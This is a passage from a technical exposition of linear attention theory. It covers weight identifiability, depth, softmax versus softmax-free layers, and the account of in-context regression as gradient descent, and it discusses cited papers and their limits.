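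A single softmax-free head cannot compute a function that violates an equation of this kind, but a function that satisfies the equation may still be impossible for the head to compute. For this example, Marchetti, Connelly and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Points of Degenerate Metrics on Algebraic Varieties*, add two inequalities, $c_2^2 \ge 4c_1c_3$ and $c_5^2 \ge 4c_4c_6$. The polynomial $(y_1^2+y_2^2)(x_1+x_2)$ satisfies the equation but violates both inequalities. A single head cannot produce it because $v \cdot y$ is zero for some nonzero $y$, while $y_1^2+y_2^2$ is zero only at $y=0$. Two heads can produce it together, one reading $y_1$ and the other $y_2$.

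For longer token vectors, we can group the terms by the query entry they contain. Each group is a quadratic polynomial in $y$, and all groups share the factor $v \cdot y$. The remaining factors correspond to the columns of $U$, so they span a space whose dimension is at most the rank of $U$. Alexandr and colleagues turn these two facts into explicit equations. For two tokens of three entries and a score matrix of rank one, a single output entry must satisfy 10 linear, 45 quadratic and 10 cubic equations.

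The equations also help describe training. Marchetti and colleagues used them to find the critical points of the squared error in the two-token example, which are the functions where its gradient vanishes. With three or more generic training examples, there are 14 critical points, counting complex solutions and excluding points where the set of functions is not smooth. With two examples, there is a curve of perfect fits and two lines on which the error is constant.

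### Recovering the weights of one layer

Weights are identifiable if the input-output function determines them. In the example, factoring the polynomial recovers them up to scale. The terms with $x_1$ form $3y_1^2 + 6y_1y_2 = 3y_1(y_1+2y_2)$, and those with $x_2$ form $y_1^2 + 3y_1y_2 + 2y_2^2 = (y_1+y_2)(y_1+2y_2)$. The common factor $y_1 + 2y_2$ gives $v = (1, 2)$, and the other factors give the columns of $U$, $(3, 0)$ and $(1, 1)$. The scale is undetermined because doubling $U$ and halving $V$ leaves the function unchanged.

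Henry, Marchetti and Kohn (2024), in *Geometry of Lightning Self-Attention*, prove that this holds for almost all softmax-free layers with at least two tokens. Their proof also relies on the fact that polynomials factor in only one way. Besides layers that always output zero, the exceptions are layers in which $U$ and $V$ both have rank one. Such a layer outputs

$$h \sum_j (v\cdot x_j)(k\cdot x_j)(q\cdot x_i)$$

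for some vectors $h$, $v$, $k$ and $q$. Swapping $v$ and $k$ does not change this sum. A head that matches tokens on one feature and passes on another is therefore the same function as a head that does the reverse, so the function cannot reveal which feature is the key and which is the value. With softmax, the two heads differ. Henry and colleagues prove that a single softmax layer determines both $U$ and $V$, including their scale, unless $V$ is zero.

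The query and key matrices are never separately identifiable, with or without softmax, because only their product affects the scores. If queries and keys have $a$ entries and the output has $d'$, the layer has $2ad + dd'$ parameters. The softmax-free functions form a space of dimension $2ad + dd' - a^2 - 1$ when $a \le d$, except at degenerate sizes. The $a^2$ comes from the freedom to change $W_Q$ and $W_K$ together without changing their product, and the 1 comes from rescaling. The example has ten parameters and five dimensions, which matches its six coefficients constrained by one equation. The dimension is a better guide than the parameter count to how much data the layer needs, and the redundant directions are flat directions in the training loss.

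The space of functions is singular (not smooth) exactly where $U$ and $V$ both have rank one or one of them is zero. Henry and colleagues suggest that this may lead training towards very low-rank solutions, since singular learning theory associates such points with the functions that networks tend to learn. They do not test this on attention. The suggestion also does not transfer directly to softmax, since most of these points are singular only because $v$ and $k$ can be swapped.

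### Tokens from a finite vocabulary

The recovery of $U$ and $V$ requires a function defined for all real-valued tokens. If tokens come from a finite vocabulary, the function contains less information. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2025), in *A Theoretical Study of (Hyper) Self-Attention through the Lens of Interactions*, consider targets of the form

$$y_i = \sum_j f(a_i, a_j)\, w(a_j),$$

where $a_j$ is the symbol at position $j$, $f$ measures how strongly one symbol affects another, and $w$ is the contribution it makes. In their main example, agents move across a grid and each one loses a point for every other agent it collides with.

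A single softmax-free layer can represent any such target exactly if each symbol has a one-hot vector, which is all zeros except for a single 1. $U$ then acts as a lookup table for $f$, and $V$ stores $w$. These vectors need one entry per symbol, and Ustaomeroglu and Qu prove that shorter vectors cannot represent all such targets exactly. A linear fully connected network would need at least on the order of $n^2$ times as many parameters, because it cannot reuse one table for every pair of positions.

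With one-hot tokens, $G$ is a diagonal matrix of symbol counts, so for a given query symbol the output is a linear function of these counts. This explains why the layer learns such targets so well. Ustaomeroglu and Qu assume that for every symbol, the training inputs containing it have counts varied enough to determine a linear function. For targets with one output number that the layer can represent, they prove that gradient descent with infinitesimal steps reaches zero training error if it starts from $U = 0$ and positive value weights. Any solution with zero training error is then also correct on new inputs, even at other lengths. In their experiment, a layer trained with 20 agents and 360 positions had an error of around $10^{-7}$ when tested with 2 to 40 agents.

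The result about other lengths depends on not dividing by the row total. The number of collisions can grow with the number of agents, but a softmax output cannot exceed the largest value it averages. Dividing the softmax-free output by $n$ would cause a similar problem. Ustaomeroglu and Qu leave softmax and stacked layers to future work.

The function determines only the product $f(a,b)\,w(b)$ for each pair of symbols. One can therefore double every score $f(a,b)$ that symbol $b$ receives and halve its value $w(b)$ without changing the function, and each symbol can be rescaled by a different factor. Ustaomeroglu and Qu's printed criterion for equivalent weights compares only the sums of these products over $b$. This is too weak because different functions can have the same sums, so the products must match for each pair. The freedom to rescale matters in practice. When they represented positions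 by sines and cosines, the trained weights looked nothing like the ones they had constructed by hand. After they converted both sets into quantities that the function does determine, the mean squared difference was about $10^{-4}$. Anyone who interprets a trained network by reading its weights faces the same ambiguity.

### Stacked layers

Feeding one softmax-free layer into another puts a cubic polynomial inside a cubic polynomial, so the degree rises to nine. If $U_1, V_1$ and $U_2, V_2$ are the weights of the two layers, the output without residual connections is

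$$\bar V\, G\, M_1\, G\, M_1^\top G\, M_2\, G\, M_1\, x_i, \qquad M_1 = U_1,\quad M_2 = V_1^\top U_2 V_1,\quad \bar V = V_2V_1.$$

Here $M_2$ is the second score matrix expressed in terms of the original tokens, and $\bar V$ combines the value matrices. Each $G$ contributes degree two and $x_i$ contributes one.

With $L$ layers the degree is $3^L$, and $G$ appears $(3^L-1)/2$ times. The last column of the table gives the number of different terms of that degree for two tokens with two entries each.

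| Layers | Degree | Number of times $G$ appears | Possible terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 20 |
| 2 | 9 | 4 | 220 |
| 3 | 27 | 13 | 4,060 |
| 4 | 81 | 40 | 95,284 |

The number of possible terms rises quickly with the size of the input. Ten tokens with ten entries each allow about 170,000 terms for one layer and 3.9 trillion for two. Computing the matrix product still takes little compute, so the number of terms is a problem for an analyst who wants to compare coefficients, but not for running the model.

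The product also shows that depth does not help the stack distinguish contexts with the same $G$. Residual connections and additional heads add terms of lower odd degree, but they do not help either, because the new token vectors are still the old ones multiplied by a matrix that depends only on $G$. A feedforward layer between the attention layers removes this limit because it changes each token nonlinearly. With a causal mask, every position has its own $G$.

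For almost all stacks without residual connections and with one head per layer, Henry and colleagues prove that only three kinds of change leave the function unaltered:

- changing the query and key matrices of a layer without changing their product;
- multiplying the output of one layer by an invertible matrix and undoing this in the next layer;
- rescaling the layers so that the factors cancel overall.

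The function therefore determines $\bar V$ and all the matrices $M_1, \dots, M_L$ up to scale. The theorem requires at least three tokens, a nonzero $\bar V$ and matrices $M_i$ of rank at least two. From the second layer on, $M_i$ must also not be skew-symmetric, that is, equal to the negative of its transpose.

If all vectors have $d$ entries, $L$ layers have $3d^2L$ parameters, but the functions they can compute form a space of dimension $d^2(L+1) - L$. A single wide layer thus has about 1.5 times as many parameters as the space has dimensions, and for deep stacks the ratio approaches 3. Henry and colleagues also give 1.5 for deep stacks, but they count $\frac{3}{2}d^2L$ parameters, half the actual number.

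The first two changes also leave a softmax stack unaltered, because they preserve every score and the final output. Rescaling does change it, because larger scores make the softmax weights more uneven. Henry and colleagues conjectured that normalisation removes only the freedom to rescale, so that $\bar V$ and the $M_i$ are unique for almost all weights. The function space would then have one more dimension per layer than without softmax. For two softmax layers, they estimated the dimension by measuring how the outputs on 250 random inputs respond to small changes in the weights. The result matched the conjecture at every width from 3 to 10. At width 3, the formulas give 25 dimensions with softmax and 23 without.

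### Why softmax needs a different proof

The proofs for softmax-free layers compare coefficients, but a softmax layer has no finite list of coefficients to compare. Roheda, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) prove in *Polynomial Denoisers on the Image Manifold* that if a softmax attention layer equals a polynomial on any open set of inputs, however small, the layer is affine, meaning its output is a linear function of the tokens plus a constant. The theorem allows a residual connection and any number of heads.

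For one head, suppose the attention output $g_i$ is a polynomial. Multiplying by the row total gives

$$\sum_j e^{s_{ij}}\,(Vx_j - g_i) = 0.$$

The brackets and the scores are both polynomials. If two scores differ by more than a constant, one of their exponentials outgrows the other along some direction, by more than any polynomial factor can offset. The terms can therefore cancel only if the brackets vanish separately for each group of scores that differ only by constants. In each group, $g_i$ must then be an average of the vectors $Vx_j$ with constant weights, which is affine. Plain averaging, with $U = 0$, is one such case.

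Roheda and colleagues prove a related result for any weights that are nonnegative and sum to one, including those in the linear attention of Katharopoulos and colleagues. A layer with such weights cannot equal a polynomial of degree above one for all inputs, because an average of the values can grow only in proportion to the tokens and the polynomial grows faster. This version of the result rules out only equality for all inputs. It does not apply to raw-score attention, but the output of raw-score attention also lacks this limit on growth.

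A softmax-free layer with a nonzero cubic term therefore never matches a softmax layer exactly, even for tiny scores. It can approximate one, as the expansion for small scores does. Both kinds of layer can also share a property such as identifiability, but that property needs a separate proof for softmax.

### Recovering the weights of softmax layers

*Identifiability and Observability of Deep Normalized Attention* (Konda, October 2026) gives such a proof. The proof covers every layer that applies a known positive function to the scores and divides by the row total, provided that the function is not constant and equals its power series near zero. The exponential used in softmax meets these conditions. The conjecture remains open for functions without such a power series.

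For softmax, the theorem requires at least two tokens and a nonzero $\bar V$. In every layer except the last, $M_i$ must also have a nonzero symmetric part $(M_i + M_i^\top)/2$. Any other weights that produce the same function then have the same $\bar V$ and the same $M_i$. If the function applied to the scores is even, as $e^{s^2}$ is, the sign of each $M_i$ remains undetermined. The model has one head per layer and no mask, residual connections, or feedforward layers, so the theorem does not cover complete transformers.

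The proof starts with inputs in which all tokens equal the same vector $m$. A weighted average of equal vectors changes nothing, so the stack outputs $\bar Vm$, which reveals $\bar V$. The next step separates two tokens slightly, to $m + \varepsilon z$ and $m - \varepsilon z$. After one softmax layer with $V$ set to the identity, the mean of the two tokens and half their difference are

$$m + \varepsilon^2 z\,(z^\top M_1 m) + O(\varepsilon^4) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \varepsilon^3 z\,(z^\top M_1 z) + O(\varepsilon^5).$$

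One can recover $M_1$ from the shift in the mean. The next layer receives tokens that differ only at order $\varepsilon^3$, so it shifts the mean at order $\varepsilon^6$, and the layer after that shifts it at order $\varepsilon^{18}$. After recovering the earlier layers, one can subtract their exact effect and recover the next matrix from the lowest-order term that remains.

The method fails if a layer makes all tokens equal. Later layers then have nothing to mix, so their score matrices can take any value without changing the function and cannot be recovered from any amount of data. A layer does this when $M_i$ is zero or, with two tokens, when $M_i$ is skew-symmetric, since $z^\top M_i z$ is then always zero. Konda has classified all such cases for two softmax layers, but some remain open for deeper stacks with three or more tokens.

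### Exact recovery and measurable recovery

Even when the weights are unique, their effect can be too small to measure. Konda counts how many times one must differentiate the function at zero input before the last score matrix affects the result. For softmax, the count is 3, 7, 19 and 55 for one to four layers.

These numbers follow from linearised softmax. Its output is $V(\bar x + \hat\Gamma U x_i)$, so the mean of the tokens passes through at order one, while the scores first appear at order three. After one layer, the differences between tokens are also of order three. The second layer changes the mean by a product of two such differences and the mean, which has order $3 + 3 + 1 = 7$. The differences are then of order nine, so the third layer's change has order $9 + 9 + 1 = 19$. Raw-score attention has no plain-average term, so its orders are 3, 9, 27 and 81. This form correctly predicts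 that deeper layers are harder to detect, but it gives the wrong orders for softmax.

Konda also measured how strongly the outputs respond to the weights when all query and key matrices are multiplied by a small common factor $t$. In a three-layer softmax model with 96 parameters, changing the weights along 44 directions has no effect on the outputs because of the exact freedoms. Of the other 52 directions, the twelve in the third layer have effects proportional to $t^{17}$, so halving $t$ makes them about 131,000 times weaker. At $t = 0.06$, the smallest effect was $7.6 \times 10^{-28}$. A double-precision numerical test that ignored effects below a ten-billionth of the largest found only 40 of the 52 directions.

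In another experiment, Konda estimated one weight in the last layer of a two-layer model from a noisy output, assuming all the other weights were known. Noise with a standard deviation of $1.6 \times 10^{-10}$ led to a typical error of 0.5%. When the noise was a thousand times larger, but still below one millionth, the error rose to 131%.

These measurements are for small query and key matrices, where the differences between tokens shrink especially fast. Residual connections can preserve these differences, so deeper layers may be easier to detect in a full transformer. Konda does not settle whether they are, or how often trained networks have weights this hard to measure.

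## Learning from examples in the prompt: the gradient-descent account

To find out what attention computes during in-context learning, theorists studied models on linear regression instead of language, so they could compare the models with familiar algorithms. Their account, in which attention layers carry out steps of gradient descent, is the most widely used result of softmax-free analysis.

Each prompt contains $n$ examples of a linear function, followed by a query input $x$. From here on, $x_j$ is the input of example $j$, a vector with $d$ entries, and $y_j = w \cdot x_j$ is its label. Each prompt has its own random vector $w$, so the model cannot memorise it. The token vectors are $z_j = (x_j, y_j)$ for the examples and $z = (x, 0)$ for the query, and the model should replace the zero with $w \cdot x$.

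### One layer as one gradient step

Gradient descent would solve this problem by starting with an estimate $\hat w$ and reducing the squared error on the examples,

$$L(\hat w) = \frac{1}{2n}\sum_j (\hat w \cdot x_j - y_j)^2, \qquad \nabla L(\hat w) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_j (\hat w \cdot x_j - y_j)\,x_j.$$

At $\hat w = 0$ the gradient is $-\frac{1}{n}\sum_j y_j x_j$. One step of size $\eta$ therefore gives

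$$\hat w_1 = \frac{\eta}{n}\sum_j y_j x_j, \qquad \hat w_1 \cdot x = \frac{\eta}{n}\sum_j y_j\,(x_j \cdot x).$$

The prediction is a sum of labels weighted by dot products, which is exactly what softmax-free attention can compute. *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* gives suitable weights. Up to a sign, they are

$$U = \begin{pmatrix} I & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad V = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & \eta \end{pmatrix}.$$

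The score matrix compares only inputs, so the score is $z_j^\top U z = x_j \cdot x$. The value matrix passes on only labels, so $V z_j = (0, \eta y_j)$. The weighted sum is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_j (x_j \cdot x)\,(0, \eta y_j) = (0,\ \hat w_1 \cdot x),$$

and the residual connection adds this to $(x, 0)$, which puts the prediction in the empty slot. The query can also attend to itself without changing the result, because its own label entry is zero.

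For example, let $w = (2, -1)$ and take the inputs $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, whose labels are 2 and −1. With $\eta = 2$, the step gives $\hat w_1 = (2, -1)$, which equals $w$. The query $(1, 0)$ has scores of 1 and 0, so the prediction is 2. The query $(-1, 0)$ has scores of −1 and 0, so the prediction is −2. If softmax turns the same scores into weights over the two examples, the predictions are 2.39 and −0.39. Changing the sign of the query should only change the sign of the prediction, but softmax cannot give the first example a negative weight.

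A single step is less accurate when the inputs vary more in one direction than in another. With the same $w$ and the inputs $(2, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, the labels are 4 and −1 and the step gives $\hat w_1 = \eta\,(4, -0.5)$. No step size makes both entries correct. Replacing the identity block in $U$ with a matrix $A$ that rescales the directions can fix this. Here, an $A$ with 0.5 and 2 on the diagonal gives $(2, -1)$ at $\eta = 1$. Optimisation researchers call this a preconditioned gradient step. The best $A$ for one prompt is the inverse of the inputs' second moment $C = \frac{1}{n}\sum_j x_j x_j^\top$, but the layer's weights are the same for all prompts, so in practice $A$ has to be a compromise between them.

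### Further layers as further steps

A second step requires the errors that remain after the first, which is why the original construction has the opposite sign. With $-\eta$ in the value matrix, the layer also changes each example's label from $y_j$ to the remaining error, $y_j - \hat w_1 \cdot x_j$, and the query slot contains $-\hat w_1 \cdot x$. An identical second layer then computes the gradient at $\hat w_1$ and changes the query slot to $-\hat w_2 \cdot x$. In this way, $L$ layers can carry out $L$ steps, and reversing the sign of the final query slot gives the prediction.

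In the second example, the best single step size is 0.8, and each step leaves 60% of the error in $\hat w$, so it takes ten layers to get below 1%. Von Oswald and colleagues found that trained models with several layers do better than the same number of plain gradient steps. Each layer also changes the inputs from $x_j$ to $(I - \gamma C)x_j$, where $\gamma$ is a number that absorbs the factor $n$. The query's input changes in the same way, so the labels remain a linear function of the inputs. In the example, setting $\gamma = 0.25$ changes the second moments from 2 and 0.5 to 0.5 and 0.38, and a gradient step of suitable size then leaves about 13% of the error. Von Oswald and colleagues call the combination of this input change and a gradient step GD++. With a separate step size and $\gamma$ for each layer, it matched a trained five-layer model almost perfectly.

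Their single-layer experiments used ten examples with ten-dimensional inputs. After they corrected for the freedom to rescale $U$ and $V$, the trained weights matched the construction. On inputs larger than those in training, the errors of both the trained layer and gradient descent grew quickly because the step size was too large. This shared failure is stronger evidence than similar accuracy, since two different algorithms could be equally accurate on the training distribution.

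The construction assumes that each token already contains both an input and its label. In text, the two are usually in different positions, so von Oswald and colleagues also trained two-layer models on alternating input and label tokens. The first layer learned to copy information from the neighbouring token, and the second then carried out one gradient step. They could not get this to work with softmax-free attention in the first layer, so they used softmax there. The gradient-descent account therefore relies on softmax for the copying step when inputs and labels are in separate tokens, as they usually are in text.

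### The best single layer

Suitable weights can exist without being the best ones, and training may not find them. In *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*, Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023) proved that a single softmax-free layer has the lowest expected error when it implements one step of preconditioned gradient descent, provided that the inputs and $w$ are Gaussian with mean zero.

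A short calculation shows why. Let the last row of $V$ be $(p, c)$, where $p$ multiplies the input and $c$ the label. Let the part of $U$ that acts on the query's input consist of a matrix $A$ with a row $b^\top$ below it. The prediction is then

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_j (p \cdot x_j + c\,y_j)\,(x_j^\top A x + y_j\, b \cdot x).$$

Multiplying out gives two kinds of terms. The terms that contain $y_j$ once add up to $\frac{1}{n}\sum_j y_j\, x_j^\top (cA + p\,b^\top)\,x$, which is a preconditioned gradient step. The others contain either no label or a squared label, so they don't change when $w$ changes sign, but the correct answer does. Since $w$ and $-w$ are equally likely, these terms can only add error. The best layer therefore has none of them, whatever its other weights are.

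It remains to find the best preconditioner $A$, with $c = 1$. The error is $w^\top(CA - I)x$. If $w$ has covariance $I$ and the inputs have covariance $\Gamma$, setting the derivative of the mean squared error to zero gives $\mathbb{E}[C^2]\,A = \Gamma$. For Gaussian inputs whose covariance has eigenvalues $\lambda_i$, the solution scales direction $i$ by

$$a_i = \frac{1}{\left(1 + \frac{1}{n}\right)\lambda_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_k \lambda_k},$$

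which is the formula that Ahn, Cheng and colleagues obtained. For long prompts, $a_i$ approaches $1/\lambda_i$. For short prompts it is smaller, because the second moment of a few examples is an unreliable guide to the covariance. With variances of 4 and 1 and 20 examples, the values are 0.225 and 0.769 instead of 0.25 and 1, so the direction with less variance shrinks more.

If all variances equal one, $a = n/(n+d+1)$, and the remaining error as a fraction of the error from always predicting zero is $(d+1)/(n+d+1)$. With five-dimensional inputs, this is 23% for 20 examples and 55% for five. With five examples, a full step ($a = 1$) would have an error of 120%, which is worse than predicting zero. Ordinary least squares would make no error with either number of examples, since five examples without noise determine $w$. The best single layer is therefore a poor regression method, and the description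 "gradient descent" gives little indication of how well it has learned the task.

Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma (2023), in *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner*, proved that every global minimum implements a gradient step. In their setting, reducing the loss amounts to bringing the layer's effective $\hat w$ closer to the solution of ridge regression, a form of least squares that allows for noise. This suggests a more modest interpretation of the result, in which the layer takes a preconditioned gradient step because that is the closest a softmax-free layer that uses the labels linearly can get to ridge regression.

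The theory is weaker for models with several layers. Ahn, Cheng and colleagues show that if the weights have the block form above, $L$ layers perform $L$ preconditioned steps. They also show that if $w$ has covariance $\Gamma^{-1}$, there are weights with preconditioners proportional to $\Gamma^{-1}$ at which the gradient of the training loss is arbitrarily close to zero. These weights may not be the global minimum, because the loss can have several critical points. In their experiments, however, three-layer models trained with the Adam optimiser converged to weights of this form, with a loss close to zero.

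### What training finds, and in what order

The output of a softmax-free layer contains products of entries of $U$ and entries of $V$, so the loss is not convex and gradient descent could in principle get stuck. Zhang, Frei and Bartlett (2023), in *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context*, proved that for a single layer trained on this task, gradient descent with infinitesimal steps reaches a global minimum from suitable random starting weights. *Learning Linear Attention in Polynomial Time* (2024) avoids the non-convexity by treating each product as a separate unknown, which is possible if the layer has enough heads. Finding the best layer then becomes ordinary linear regression on cubic features of the tokens.

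Zhang and colleagues show that even at the global minimum, the layer fails if the covariance of the inputs changes after training. Suppose the training inputs have variance one and the prompts are long, so $A = I$. If every input then doubles, $C$ becomes $4I$ and every prediction is four times too large. Least squares would be unaffected. Training on prompts with different covariances does not solve this, because one fixed matrix $A$ cannot be the inverse of all of them. Zhang and colleagues found that larger transformers with nonlinear parts were more robust to such changes, so the softmax-free layer is a misleading model of a full transformer in this respect.

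The order in which a layer learns depends on a detail that the merged score matrix hides. Consider a long prompt whose input entries are independent with variances $\lambda_i$, and let $U$ be diagonal with entries $a_i$. With the value matrix fixed at the correct scale, half the mean squared error is $\frac{1}{2}\sum_i \lambda_i(1-\lambda_i a_i)^2$. Infinitesimal gradient steps on $a_i$ itself give the first equation below. If $a_i$ is instead the product of a key entry and an equal query entry, and training adjusts those, the result is the second:

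$$\frac{da_i}{dt} = \lambda_i^2(1-\lambda_i a_i) \qquad\text{or}\qquad \frac{da_i}{dt} = 2\lambda_i^2\, a_i\,(1-\lambda_i a_i).$$

In the first case, all entries start growing immediately. In the second, each entry grows at a rate proportional to its current size, so small entries stay small for a long time and the directions with the largest variance grow first. With variances of 4 and 1 and all entries starting at 0.0001, the first entry reaches half its final value at time 0.24 and the second at time 4.6. The loss falls by 80%, stays almost flat, and then falls again.

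Yedi Zhang and colleagues analysed the training of softmax-free attention in 2025, and *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) extends their equations for small starting weights. If the key and query matrices start in a suitable identity form, their principal directions stay fixed and training changes only the scale of each. In such models, the loss commonly stays on a long plateau and then drops suddenly. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, attributes this pattern to saddle points, where the gradient nearly vanishes although the loss is not at a minimum. Training passes near one saddle after another, and the model learns a more complex solution each time. According to the survey, researchers have not fully established how this process relates to the specialisation of attention heads in realistic transformers.

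Softmax attention can also learn regression in stages. *Training Dynamics of Multi-Head Softmax Attention for In-Context Learning* (Chen, Sheen and colleagues, 2024) divides the training of a one-layer softmax model into warm-up, emergence and convergence. The plateau is therefore not just a product of removing softmax, though the equations above do not predict how long it lasts in a softmax model.

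### Using the task to study optimisation

Ahn and colleagues used the same regression task to study transformer training in *Linear Attention Is (Maybe) All You Need* (2023). Their basic model had three softmax-free layers and no feedforward layers, and each prompt had 20 examples with five-dimensional Gaussian inputs. They called this the smallest setting that had all the features they were looking for. One variant reduced the number of examples to five, and another used inputs whose lengths were occasionally extreme.

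As in full transformers, Adam reduced the loss faster than stochastic gradient descent (SGD) in all three settings, even when each optimizer used the best of ten learning rates. The gradient noise (the difference between the gradient on a small batch and the full gradient) was also heavy-tailed, with very large values much more common than under a Gaussian distribution.

Ahn and colleagues also compared how unevenly the loss curves in different directions under SGD and Adam. They divided the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of second derivatives by the median eigenvalue rather than the smallest, which may be zero. A large ratio makes training difficult because a step that is safe in the most sharply curved direction is too short in the others. The table shows the ratio for SGD divided by the ratio for Adam. The values for the full transformer come from earlier work by Jiang and colleagues.

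| Model | After 750 steps | After 1,250 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Full transformer, layer 15 | 1.65 | 2.01 |
| Full transformer, layer 17 | 1.91 | 1.43 |
| Full transformer, layer 22 | 3.54 | 2.28 |
| Softmax-free, 20 examples | 1.76 | 1.58 |
| Softmax-free, 5 examples | 3.14 | 5.98 |
| Softmax-free, 20 examples, extreme inputs | 9.57 | 6.53 |

All values are above one, so SGD moved through more unevenly curved regions than Adam in both kinds of model. The sizes of the values are less informative, since the value of 9.57 has a standard deviation of 13.3. The table supports a shared tendency, but not the stronger claim in one of the paper's headings that the two kinds of model have the same loss landscape.

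Ahn and colleagues also used the small model to run controlled experiments. When they drew inputs of equal length, the gradient noise had lighter tails and both optimisers converged faster, but Adam's relative advantage hardly changed. Heavy-tailed noise therefore cannot fully explain that advantage. The gap between the optimisers widened as the number of layers increased from two to eight.

Where the simplified model and language models behave alike, the causes may differ. Three softmax-free layers compute a polynomial of degree up to 27 in the tokens, which will occasionally be very large when the inputs are Gaussian. Softmax averages cannot grow this way, so heavy tails in the simplified model may come partly from the missing softmax, while those in language models may come from the data or other parts of the network. Ahn and colleagues acknowledge that their findings lack a firm theoretical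 basis and that regression may not capture the features of language.

Regression favours the simplified model, which learned faster than softmax attention here, because the correct answer is linear in the query and in the labels, as is a gradient step. Softmax attention first has to cancel the plain average of the labels. *Context Collapse* (2026) cites softmax-free heads' strong performance on regression as a reason to study them. This performance is a good reason to use the model to study regression, but it weakens the case for treating the model as a stand-in for softmax attention. When the prompt is long enough, though, softmax attention behaves almost linearly on such tasks, and Boursier and Boyer use this to transfer results about training.

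### Do pretrained language models learn this way?

Von Oswald and colleagues suggested that in-context learning in language models arises from similar mechanisms, though they expected their findings to explain only part of a complex process. In *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) object that the evidence supports a much weaker claim. Constructions show that some weights make a transformer carry out gradient descent, and experiments show that training on regression prompts can produce them. But language models train on ordinary text, which is not a series of examples from one family of tasks in a fixed format.

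Shen and colleagues compare the key and query matrices in the construction with those of LLaMA-7B, an open language model with seven billion parameters. At the size they assume for LLaMA-7B, more than 99.99% of the entries in the construction's matrices are zero, while the actual matrices have far fewer entries near zero. This difference does not rule out the construction, because sparsity depends on the choice of coordinates. Rotating all token vectors by a matrix $R$ and replacing $U$ with $R U R^\top$ leaves every score unchanged but generally fills in the zeros. A better test would use a property that rotation preserves, such as the rank of $U$.

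Shen and colleagues also point out that the weights of GPT-J, another open language model, kept changing during training while its in-context learning ability stayed about the same. They conclude that a single set of weights cannot explain the ability. But different sets of weights can compute the same function, so this observation does not rule out a gradient step either.

The order of the examples poses a more serious problem for the gradient-descent account. A gradient step on the whole set of examples adds up their contributions, so their order does not affect the result. But when Shen and colleagues put eight news-classification examples into ten different orders, the output probabilities of LLaMA-7B varied considerably, and more than they did after fine-tuning with SGD or Adam, which can depend on order. This rules out an exact step on the whole set as a full description of the model's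 behaviour, but not every related algorithm. In a stack of layers with a causal mask, each example's remaining error depends only on the examples up to that point, so even the softmax-free construction becomes sensitive to order from the second layer on.

Shen and colleagues then compared prompting with actual gradient descent on the same examples. They fine-tuned LLaMA-7B for 200 passes over one to eight examples and examined the ten most probable next tokens on four classification datasets. Prompting and fine-tuning had fewer of these tokens in common than two prompts with the same examples in different orders. Fine-tuning was also less accurate than prompting in most settings. It reached 36% to 49% accuracy with eight examples, depending on the dataset, and needed 512 examples to reach 65% to 75%. They suggest that the examples in a prompt help the model recognise a task it already knows,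 instead of teaching it the task from scratch.

These results are strong evidence against the idea that prompting is equivalent to fine-tuning the whole model. They are weaker evidence against the account of von Oswald and colleagues, in which the gradient step applies to a small linear model represented inside the forward pass. To test that version, Shen and colleagues fine-tuned only the value matrix of a single middle or late layer, and the outputs again differed from those of prompting. They acknowledge that they could not search all possible internal models, and the internal model need not correspond to any one weight matrix. It is therefore still unknown whether language models use something like gradient descent for some tasks. The regression results alone cannot settle this, because they come from models trained only on regression.

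### Classification, and what softmax adds

The gradient-descent account does not depend entirely on raw scores. Ahn, Cheng and colleagues also found the best layer when ReLU replaces softmax, assuming that the inputs are Gaussian with variance one and that the labels do not affect the scores. Its score matrix has the same form as with raw scores but a different scale. With 20 examples and five-dimensional inputs, the scale is 1.21 instead of 0.77, because ReLU sets about half of the scores to zero and the remaining scores must be larger to compensate.

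*Softmax > Linear* (Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh, 2025) extended the account to softmax and to classification, which is closer to predicting the next word. In its task, all inputs have length one. Each prompt has five random class vectors, hidden from the model, and each input belongs to the class whose vector is nearest. The label $y_j$ is now a one-hot vector with one entry per class.

The derivation starts from a linear classifier that computes one number per class, the logits, and converts them into probabilities with a softmax at the output. This output softmax is separate from the one in attention. If all parameters are zero, every one of $K$ classes has probability $1/K$, and one gradient step on the usual cross-entropy loss gives the logits

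$$\frac{\eta}{n}\sum_j \left(y_j - \tfrac{1}{K}\mathbf{1}\right)(x_j \cdot x).$$

The term with $1/K$ adds the same number to every logit, so the output softmax cancels it. The remaining term is $\frac{\eta}{n}\sum_j y_j\,(x_j \cdot x)$, the same expression as in regression, and a softmax-free layer can compute it.

The next step replaces the dot product with a kernel, a function $k(x_j, x)$ that measures similarity and equals a dot product between longer feature vectors. Gradient descent on a linear classifier that uses those features gives the same formula with $k(x_j, x)$ in place of $x_j \cdot x$. For the Gaussian kernel with width $\sigma$, and inputs of length one,

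$$k(x_j, x) = e^{-\|x_j - x\|^2/(2\sigma^2)} = e^{-1/\sigma^2}\, e^{x_j \cdot x/\sigma^2}.$$

Apart from a constant, this is the exponential of a score. Unnormalised exponential attention therefore carries out one gradient step in the kernel's feature space, with a fixed step size. Softmax attention also divides by the row total. If the value matrix multiplies the labels by $c$, its output is

$$c\,\frac{\sum_j y_j\, e^{x_j \cdot x/\sigma^2}}{\sum_j e^{x_j \cdot x/\sigma^2}} = \frac{\eta(X)}{n}\sum_j y_j\, k(x_j, x), \qquad \eta(X) = \frac{c\,n}{\sum_j k(x_j, x)}.$$

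Dividing by the row total replaces the fixed step size with one that depends on the prompt and the query. The step is small when many examples lie near the query and large when few do.

Suppose a query in a crowded region has three nearby examples, two from class A with kernel values of 0.9 each and one from class B with a value of 0.8. Another query, in a sparse region, has one example from class A with a value of 0.3 and one from class B with a value of 0.1. If the kernel sums are multiplied by a fixed factor of 5, the model assigns class A a probability of 99% in the crowded region and 73% in the sparse one. With softmax and $c = 5$, the probabilities are 87% and 92%. The fixed factor makes the model most confident where there are many examples, even if they disagree, while softmax makes its confidence depend on each class's share of the total kernel value.

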